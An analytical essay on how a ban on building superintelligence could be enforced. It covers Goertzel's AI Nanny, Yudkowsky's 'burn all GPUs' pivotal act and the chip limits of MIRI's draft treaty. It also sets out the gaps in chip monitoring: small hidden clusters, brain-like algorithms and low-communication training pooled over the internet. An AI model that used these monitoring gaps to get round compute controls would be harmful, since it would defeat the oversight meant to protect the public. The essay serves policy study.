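# Routes to superintelligence that avoid large GPU clusters, and what a ban on rivals would have to cover

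## Mandates to block rival superintelligence, and what watching chips covers

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest, whatever it is made of. Nobody has built one. Some researchers think the first one could take control of the world from people, or kill them, if its makers do not know how to give it safe goals. A few have therefore proposed giving an AI system or an institution the task of preventing anyone from building one. This task is called a blocking mandate, and the system or institution that carries it out is called the guardian. In most versions, the mandate would end once people know how to build a superintelligence safely.

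The detailed plans rely mainly on controlling hardware. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting billions of numerical parameters to fit data. This adjusting, called training, takes thousands of specialised chips that only a handful of companies can make. A guardian that knows where the chips are can limit what people train on them, an approach called compute governance. But training neural networks is only one route to superintelligence. Others include running a computer model of a particular person's brain and improving human thinking through genetics, and a guardian that watches chips might not notice either.

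### The AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) gives an early and unusually full description of a guardian. Its "AI Nanny" would postpone the Singularity, the moment when machines far more intelligent than people begin to drive events. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build intelligent machines himself, came to the idea with some reluctance. He reasoned from five premises. He regarded the first four as likely but uncertain: that nobody can practicably halt technical progress; that, as it continues, small groups with little money or training can do more and more damage; that people also become less and less able to monitor what others are developing and to step in; and that a guardian is much easier to build than an AI that would predictably bring about a good Singularity. The fifth, which he regarded as a value judgement, was that a permanent or very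 long ban on new technology is undesirable.

The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and physical. It would control a large force of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. It would choose its actions by calculating which of them best served an explicit set of goals, and its designers would program in the following:

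- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly
- a mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods
- a mandate to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance
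- a mandate to stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals

Goertzel admits that the 200-year figure is somewhat arbitrary. A year later, his *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) described a Nanny that would either delay the Singularity or prevent it forever.

The mandate against threatening technologies is the one that would block rivals, and it does not mention hardware. It would cover a rival AI, an emulated brain or a group of engineered geniuses if the Nanny judged them a threat. Because the mandate is so broad and the Nanny cannot know beforehand which laboratory matters, it has to watch everything. The Nanny, a machine, also has to decide what counts as a threat.

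Goertzel considered whether the Nanny could recognise a technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. He compared the Nanny to a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The analogy is reasonable as long as the Nanny stays well ahead of the people it supervises. But the Nanny is not allowed to raise its own intelligence quickly, so it has little means of catching up with a rival that it has missed. The rest of the design also depends on the Nanny staying ahead. Goertzel addressed the worry that any AI will come to seek power for itself by replying that the argument holds for AIs that compete with others of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody slipped past its defences.

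Another objection is that the Nanny would be no easier to build safely than the superintelligence it postpones. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals stay good for people however powerful it becomes. Goertzel found this kind of claim implausible because he thought the hardest of those problems was keeping a system's goals fixed while it redesigns itself, and the Nanny would not redesign itself. But he granted that stating the Nanny's goals precisely is a hard problem with no perfect solution. A machine in charge of the world's robots and cameras could do enormous harm through a misstated goal even if it never changed its own code, so Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger argument here.

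Goertzel thought it could be installed either by a single party acting without asking the rest of the world, or by the most powerful governments if they cooperated more closely than they did in 2011. The later literature is split in much the same way.

### Destroying all GPUs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave the best-known example of a guardian that acts without permission, a much narrower machine than the Nanny. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) starts from the observation that GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI training runs) are everywhere and that knowledge of algorithms keeps improving. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors hold back together,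 he argues, they only delay the day when a weaker actor can do it, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that the first developers of a sufficiently powerful AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines that find and destroy the chips. He does not recommend this, because the machines would have to operate in the open environment, among people, and he thinks it needlessly hard to make an AI do that safely. He offers the example as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be. He also holds that no weak, safe AI could perform a pivotal act, because the ability to stop every other AI project on Earth itself makes an AI dangerous.

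*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, points out that a laboratory intending to burn the world's GPUs will create a great deal of fear. This is a strong political objection to a private guardian, but a weaker one to a guardian that governments have agreed on.

A different kind of objection, raised early in online discussion of the example, is that the machines need some definition of a GPU. People would study what the machines destroyed and build AI on whatever they left alone. Ordinary processors (CPUs) can train neural networks, only more slowly. Chip designers could work out which features mark a chip for destruction and produce an accelerator without them. One round of destruction would not be enough either, since factories would rebuild the stock within a generation. The guardian would have to keep enforcing its definition against people looking for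 gaps in it.

The reply was that the gaps would take a long time to exploit. If a GPU is about 20 times better than a CPU for training, and the cost of reaching a given result halves every 16 months, CPUs would need a little over four halvings, or just under six years, to match today's GPUs. The true delay would probably be much longer, because the halving rate reflects both better GPUs and better algorithms that researchers found by running many cheap experiments on GPUs. Without the chips, both sources of progress would slow down, and the estimate would grow from years to decades. A guardian does not need to guarantee safety forever, and a delay of decades would be worth a lot.

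The figures are rough, but the reply is convincing when the substitute is a worse version of the same machine. It does not apply to routes that never depended mainly on GPUs. Losing GPUs would not make a project to raise human intelligence through genetics 20 times more expensive, although the project may lose some useful tools.

### Several paths at once

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the five paths to superintelligence he considers plausible: artificial intelligence; whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed model of a scanned brain; biological cognition, meaning better human brains; brain-computer interfaces; and networks and organisations, in which people and machines together think better than any of them alone. In an article for The Conversation the same year, Bostrom split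 machine intelligence into designs that borrow principles from the brain, designs derived from mathematics, and searches by brute computational force, and kept brain emulation and biological enhancement as separate paths. He did not claim to know which path would reach superintelligence first.

Somebody is more likely to reach superintelligence if there are several paths to it. If path i succeeds by some date with probability pᵢ, and the five paths are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅). With invented probabilities of 50% for artificial intelligence and 5% for each of the other four paths, the total is about 59%. If a guardian completely closes the artificial intelligence path and leaves the others alone, the total falls to about 19%, which is much lower but still far from zero.

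The assumption that the paths are independent is convenient but surely false. In The Conversation, Bostrom expected research on brain emulation to contribute to brain-inspired AI before it achieved emulation. He also expected enhanced people to bring forward the point at which machines surpass everyone, because they would be better computer scientists. Closing one path may push talent and money into the others, or it may slow them by taking away the AI tools they rely on. The net effect is unclear, and the 19% should not be treated as an estimate.

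### The chip limits of a draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a guardian based on chips is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), whose four lead authors work at MIRI. Its fifteen articles, published with commentary, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. An earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same central ban and main definitions, but gives power to an agency with a fifteen-member council, while the later text has a council of two. In both, the guardian is an institution backed by inspectors, intelligence services and, as a last resort, military force.

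The limits use two units. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent is hardware as fast as one NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques from an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, except for specific uses such as medicine. The ceiling for further training of models that existed before the agreement is 10^23 FLOP.

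These numbers are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement gives an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The drafters deliberately set the ceiling below current practice because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling.

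A limit on training is of little use if the guardian cannot see the training, so a second limit covers hardware. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Since one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, the limit is equivalent to roughly 50 to 160 home computers. It applies to chips in one place, chips whose connections total more than 25 gigabits per second, and chips networked to work on the same task, so on paper it also covers a cluster spread over many houses.

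The two limits belong together because the largest legal unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, can enter the monitored range (10^22 FLOP) in about a week but needs about two years to reach the forbidden range (10^24 FLOP). An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, about twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of the theoretical speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second and take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long. The rules count 8-bit operations in full, so a developer gains no extra allowance by computing with less precision.

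Larger clusters are faster but easier to find. For each cluster size, the table shows how long a cluster needs, how hard the drafters think it is to detect, and their schedule for bringing all clusters above that size under monitoring.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | easy | day 1 |
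| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | probably fairly easy | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | unclear | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | perhaps quite difficult below this size | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | challenging | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | no attempt | never |

The gradient has mostly physical causes. An H100 draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, so it requires substations and transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Sixteen chips need 11 kilowatts and fit in a room. Scher and colleagues rate satellite surveillance as very useful down to 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and of no use below that. Finding small clusters therefore depends on mandatory reporting, sales records, sting operations, informants and monitoring of the black market. The drafters think smugglers have probably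 already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The agreement allows two years to track down all clusters between 16 and 100 chips, but a hidden cluster of 90 chips would take only about 130 days to pass 10^24 FLOP. During those two years, a careful cheat with a few million dollars of hardware could break the central prohibition before being caught, a gap that gets little discussion. With the algorithms of 2025, this would produce a model somewhat below DeepSeek-V3, which is not a catastrophe. The gap becomes serious only if much better algorithms are found, which is why the agreement restricts research as well as chips.

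### What the definitions take in

Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means". Read alone, that phrase is as broad as the Nanny's mandate, but what it covers depends on how artificial superintelligence is defined. Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, and artificial superintelligence as any AI with cognitive abilities so far above human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

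A brain emulation seems to count as AI, because it is a computer program that performs tasks requiring cognition. An emulation capable enough to destroy humanity would count as artificial superintelligence, even though it began as a copy of a person. A person with enhanced genes seems to fall outside the definition, because counting a brain as a computational system would make every human being an AI, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. An organisation of very able people falls outside for the same reason. A person with a brain-computer interface is a harder case, because the definition covers the computer but not its user.

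The general ban is also wider than the rules that enforce it. The agreement defines a "training run" as a process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient methods or some other kind of search or learning. The builders of an emulation would take most of its parameters from a scan, so they might never conduct a training run in this sense. In that case, the limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would not apply to them, and neither would the presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. Their computers would still be subject to monitoring if they exceeded 16 H100-equivalents, and an inspector could then ask what the machines were doing.

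Hardware raises a similar problem. Under the agreement, only an "advanced" chip, meaning one made with a 28-nanometre process or finer, can count as an AI chip. This excludes chips made with older processes, however well they might run some new type of AI. The unit of capacity is also based on multiplying numbers in a digital format, so it is unclear how an inspector should rate a device that computes with analog currents.

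The drafters know that their plan depends on the current way of building AI. In the commentary on the definitions, they concede that if a new paradigm emerged, especially one that needs fewer AI chips than deep learning (the training of large neural networks), the agreement would likely need an update and might become substantially harder to enforce. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the same concession. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues write that other paradigms would probably use far less computation and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success."

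The proposed remedy is to restrict the research itself. The ban on dangerous work already covers AI paradigms other than machine learning. The commentary names several fields that might need restrictions later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body can immediately change which research is restricted. After thirty days, the United States and China must both agree to the change.

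Such a restriction would be harder to enforce against small projects than large ones. The drafters expect intelligence services to notice large projects that involve many researchers and AI chips. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and inspectors could interview a good share of a group that small. But an attempt to develop a different kind of machine intelligence "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware", and those researchers need not come from the top AI companies. The guardian would have no satellite images or sales records to reveal such a project, so it would depend on informants and luck.

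As of late 2026, the other routes are less urgent than the chip route because AI trained on large clusters is far ahead of them all. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and biological enhancement has not produced anyone outside the ordinary human range. While the chip route stays open, the others hardly affect when superintelligence arrives, because training on chips will very probably get there first. In the invented numbers above, they raise the total from 50% to 59%. Once a guardian closes the chip route, they account for all of the remaining 19%. A halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, would also give the slower routes time they don't have in an open race.

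## How much computation a human-level mind needs

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents works only if nobody can build a superintelligence with less. Today's leading models need far more, but they all use one family of algorithms, and a different kind might need less. The only other example of general intelligence is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that the minimum computation matters because regulation and monitoring have a reasonable chance of stopping an algorithm that needs thousands of high-end GPUs, and a much worse chance of stopping one that runs on a gaming PC. The same reasoning applies to unusual hardware. A guardian can ignore a laboratory with one rack of experimental chips if a human-level mind needs thousands of H100s, but that rack may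 be enough if the mind needs only one.

### Estimates based on the brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation.

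Carlsmith gave most weight to the method of counting what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries on average 0.1 to 1 pulses ("spikes") per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second in total. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Another method estimates the computation needed for a region whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusted this less, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex is doing. The third method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per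 second, so if every FLOP requires at least one erasure, the brain cannot do more than that many FLOP per second. He only briefly mentioned the last method, which is based on how much information moves around inside the brain.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, with a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are guesses about what would suffice, and a cleverer algorithm might need less. He also warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

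Some later estimates were lower and others higher. Byrnes argued that 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are the better figures, that one FLOP per spike is plenty, and that 10^14 FLOP per second is therefore a very conservative upper bound. He expected the true figure to be lower still, mainly because imitating a machine part by part takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. For example, the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, though imperfect imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC from early 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people had known how to build one for about three years. At the time, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus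 was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 3,000 times his bound.

### Sixteen chips and a billion seconds

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second, one H100 matches one brain in raw rate. The largest legal unmonitored cluster then has enough computing power for 16 human-level minds, or for one that thinks 16 times as fast as a person. A person can grow up and become an expert in a billion seconds, about 32 years. Learning for that long at the same rate takes 10^24 FLOP, exactly the level at which the agreement bans training. The match seems to be a coincidence, since the drafters based their ceiling on existing AI models.

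The table repeats both calculations for other brain estimates. Like the drafters' own figures, it counts about 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100.

| Rate that matches one brain (FLOP/s) | Brains matched by 16 H100s | Computation in a billion seconds (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1,600 | 10^22 | 7 days |
| 10^14 | 160 | 10^23 | 73 days |
| 10^15 | 16 | 10^24 | 2 years |
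| 10^17 | 0.16 | 10^26 | 200 years |

Depending on which estimate in Carlsmith's range is right, the computation in a lifetime of learning could take a legal cluster a week or be completely infeasible for it. The comparison also omits several factors, most of which would make the small cluster look less dangerous if included.

The billion seconds cover only learning after birth. A newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to find, and developers would have to find something equally good. Byrnes thinks a small team could do this by trial and error, because whatever evolution built in has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. The genome's size does limit how much information developers would need to specify, but it is little evidence of how hard that information is to find.

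Memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. Carlsmith assumed that memory would never limit the processor, while noting that in practice it often does. A synapse stores information where it computes, but a GPU has to fetch its data. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell points out that a 2022 GPU could perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second. If each of 10^14 synapses needs one byte, a brain-sized model takes up 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* arrives at a similar scale, with about 1,000 GPUs running about 1,000 brain-sized agents that share one set of parameters. That averages one GPU per agent, but nobody could run a single agent on a single GPU. A cluster of that size is about 60 times the legal limit and much easier to find.

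Byrnes replied that the brain uses its synapses very wastefully and stores perhaps 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. Two H100s can hold 100 gigabytes. But Byrnes conceded that a system needs far more storage to learn than to hold what it has learned, so his figure is a better estimate for running a mind than for training one. The safety of the 16-chip limit depends heavily on this unsettled question.

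Training also takes more computation than a human lifetime if the algorithm learns more slowly than people do. Byrnes estimates that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he quotes an estimated ratio of several hundred million, apparently extrapolated from language models. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second, the human ratio implies about 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training and the AI ratio about 10^31, which is far more than any training run so far has used. Even then, a guardian would have to stay on watch after somebody had trained such a model, because Byrnes expects the finished model to leak sooner or later, and adapting it takes little hardware.

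All these figures are for one successful run of the right algorithm. Nobody knows that algorithm, and a thousand failed attempts at 10^24 FLOP each would keep 16 H100s busy for 2,000 years. Researchers would test most ideas on much smaller models, so the search should take less computation than that, but nobody can say how much less.

### A brain-like algorithm on ten chips

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) uses these low estimates to argue against compute governance. He expects that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained neural networks behind today's leading AI systems, will never reach superintelligence, however large they get. He thinks they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the brain has. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer of about 100 million similar units, which he regards as a nearly uniform learning algorithm. Not much evolution separates people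 from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science and rockets using this one design, without modification.

Byrnes argues that whoever finds the algorithm will need only about one gaming GPU to run and even train a human-level system, and about a thousandth of the computation that went into the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. That is just inside the range in which the agreement requires approval, and 16 H100s could do it in about two weeks. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which the agreement would let them own without telling anyone.

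Byrnes also expects almost no warning before superintelligence. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself, and most of the hard work would be over by the time it did anything impressive. Byrnes guesses that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could then train one, and that knowing where all the giant data centres are would be "only marginally helpful". He expects brain-like AI to arrive probably in 5 to 25 years.

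In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects people to find a poor version of any new algorithm first and make up for its faults with large clusters. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but they took many years to develop, so a simple core does not imply quick progress. Chess and Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human skill. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

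Other replies to *Foom & Doom 1* dispute that the brain relies on an undiscovered method. One points out that several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match but don't substantially beat the Transformer, the design behind most LLMs. This suggests that most of the gains come from scale.

Over the past decade, the computation behind language models grew about ten-million-fold, and their abilities grew with it. This supports the critics, but it doesn't rule out a better algorithm. Byrnes points out that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, as when researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search for a better algorithm only as everyday productivity tools, like code editors. If they can do more than that, a small group could use them to find the algorithm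 sooner.

A blocking mandate would weaken Greenblatt's reply, which relies on groups with large clusters building powerful AI first. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI. But he explicitly excluded periods in which governance holds the other groups back, and a guardian exists to create such a period. The mandate would also prevent the large experiments that, on his account, produce the first working version. Another commenter expects limits on computation to bring the new algorithm sooner by forcing laboratories to innovate. The loss of experiments probably matters more for the first few years, but it is much harder to say which effect would matter more over a halt of several decades.

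### Algorithmic progress and shrinking limits

Even without a brain-like algorithm, a fixed limit on chips gets weaker as algorithms and training data improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a result that needs C FLOP today will need C/g^t after t years. Scher and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who put g at about 3 for 2012 to 2023. At that rate, about two and a half years from now one H100 could do what takes 16 today, since 3^2.5 is about 16.

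Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training computation that any model had used to reach each level of a capability index, and measures how fast that minimum fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. A commenter objected that the result comes from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous computation to make up for inefficient methods, which makes every later model look efficient by comparison.

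Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The research group calls the evidence shoddy, because developers often do not publish how much computation they used and models max out benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to show long-term trends. At the low end, Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, credits better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer itself, with less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at a 600th of the training cost. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the chips and 8 to better data.

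| Estimate | Yearly factor g | One H100 does the work of 16 after | A 10^24 FLOP result needs 10^22 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3 | 10.6 years | 17.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.2 years | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 8 months | 13 months |

These rates come from a period when the largest training runs kept growing, and a ban would end that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training small Transformers with and without the main improvements made since 2017. They also compared them with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.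 The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, while most of the other improvements gave small gains that did not grow. The researchers estimated that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was less than 100-fold for small training runs, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold.

If they are right, much of the measured progress came from developers getting more benefit from an old invention as they bought more chips. A cap on computation would stop that part of the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws the related conclusion that attempts to limit algorithmic progress without limiting computation will probably fail. The evidence is thin, however. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The agreement also allows runs of 10^22 FLOP without approval. A run of that size is 10,000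 times larger than the largest experiment and already gets much of the Transformer's advantage.

Better data is a separate source of gains, and a ban would affect it less directly. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. A halt would stop the best teachers from improving, though people would keep using models they had already downloaded. Distillation also mainly helps a rival match existing models, and nobody has yet built a superintelligent one.

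For these reasons g would probably fall under an effective halt, perhaps to well below 3. If it stayed at 3, an ordinary home computer, with a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity, could do what 16 H100s do today within three and a half to five years. The parties can lower the limits as algorithms improve, but the drafters don't plan to look for single H100s, let alone home computers.

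## Computing pooled over the internet

Pooled computing uses GPUs to train the same kind of neural network as a large data centre does. It escapes monitoring of large clusters only because its machines sit in many places and exchange data over the internet. The terms of the draft agreement cover such a pool, but it is much harder to find than a building that draws 70 megawatts.

### One owner or many

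*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse in policy discussions. In distributed training, one organisation runs a single job across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines and, ideally, no central body coordinates them. The two use much the same algorithms but pose different problems for a guardian.

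A company linking its own data centres is the easier case. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction. But even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, about four times what 100,000 H100s need before cooling, so satellite images would reveal every site. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them.

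In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to matter, so a government has a short list to watch. The article adds that linking many small sites would require laying a lot of fibre, which is easy to track. This second argument has since weakened. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing networks can more or less provide. That model is small, however, and the list of owners is as short as before. A guardian that counts chips by owner as well as by building can probably handle this case.

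### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

Many small owners are harder to watch, but they also find it much harder to train anything. The simplest way to share out training is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model. One step goes like this:

1. Each machine runs its own portion of a batch of text through its copy.
2. It calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, which shows how to adjust that parameter to fit the text better.
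3. The machines exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every machine applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

In a data centre, machines can exchange gradients in less than a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over home internet connections for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, one gradient is about 2.7 terabytes, which each machine has to both send and receive. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so a single exchange would take about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 exchanges. The exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the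 largest model the machines could train would have about 600 million parameters, less than half as many as GPT-2 had in 2019.

Besides slow connections, pooled training has to cope with machines that fail or leave. Every machine waits for the average, so one failure stops them all. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's training of a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Meta owned the cluster and could restart from a saved copy. In a pool of volunteers, somebody may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress. The slowest volunteer would also hold up everyone else. In addition, a home computer's GPU lacks the memory for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

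### Training with less communication

Low-communication training reduces how often machines exchange data and how much they send. The best-known method is DiLoCo, published in 2023. Each machine starts with a copy of the shared model and trains it alone for H steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference. DiLoCo averages these differences, uses the average as a gradient to update the shared model, and starts every machine again from the result. Its developers could raise H to 500 with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the data sent by a factor of 500 compared with exchanging data after every step.

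The machines can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each machine kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later updates, so small adjustments were eventually sent too.

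Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps, so the two savings together reduce communication by a factor of about 4,400. The same factor would cut the 5,000 years of communication to a little over one year. This calculation is crude because it ignores how a larger pool shares its updates, but it helps explain why Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will not limit pooled training any time soon.

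Both methods still need each participant to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers, and the corrections travel back. Doubling the model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the calculation, so communication takes a smaller share of the time in larger models.

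Avraham and colleagues split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, assigned several machines to each, and compressed the activations about 100-fold. When a machine dropped out, the software sent its work to another at the same stage. On the volunteers' machines, a typical piece of work took 276 milliseconds to compute and 139 to communicate, so the network was no longer the main bottleneck.

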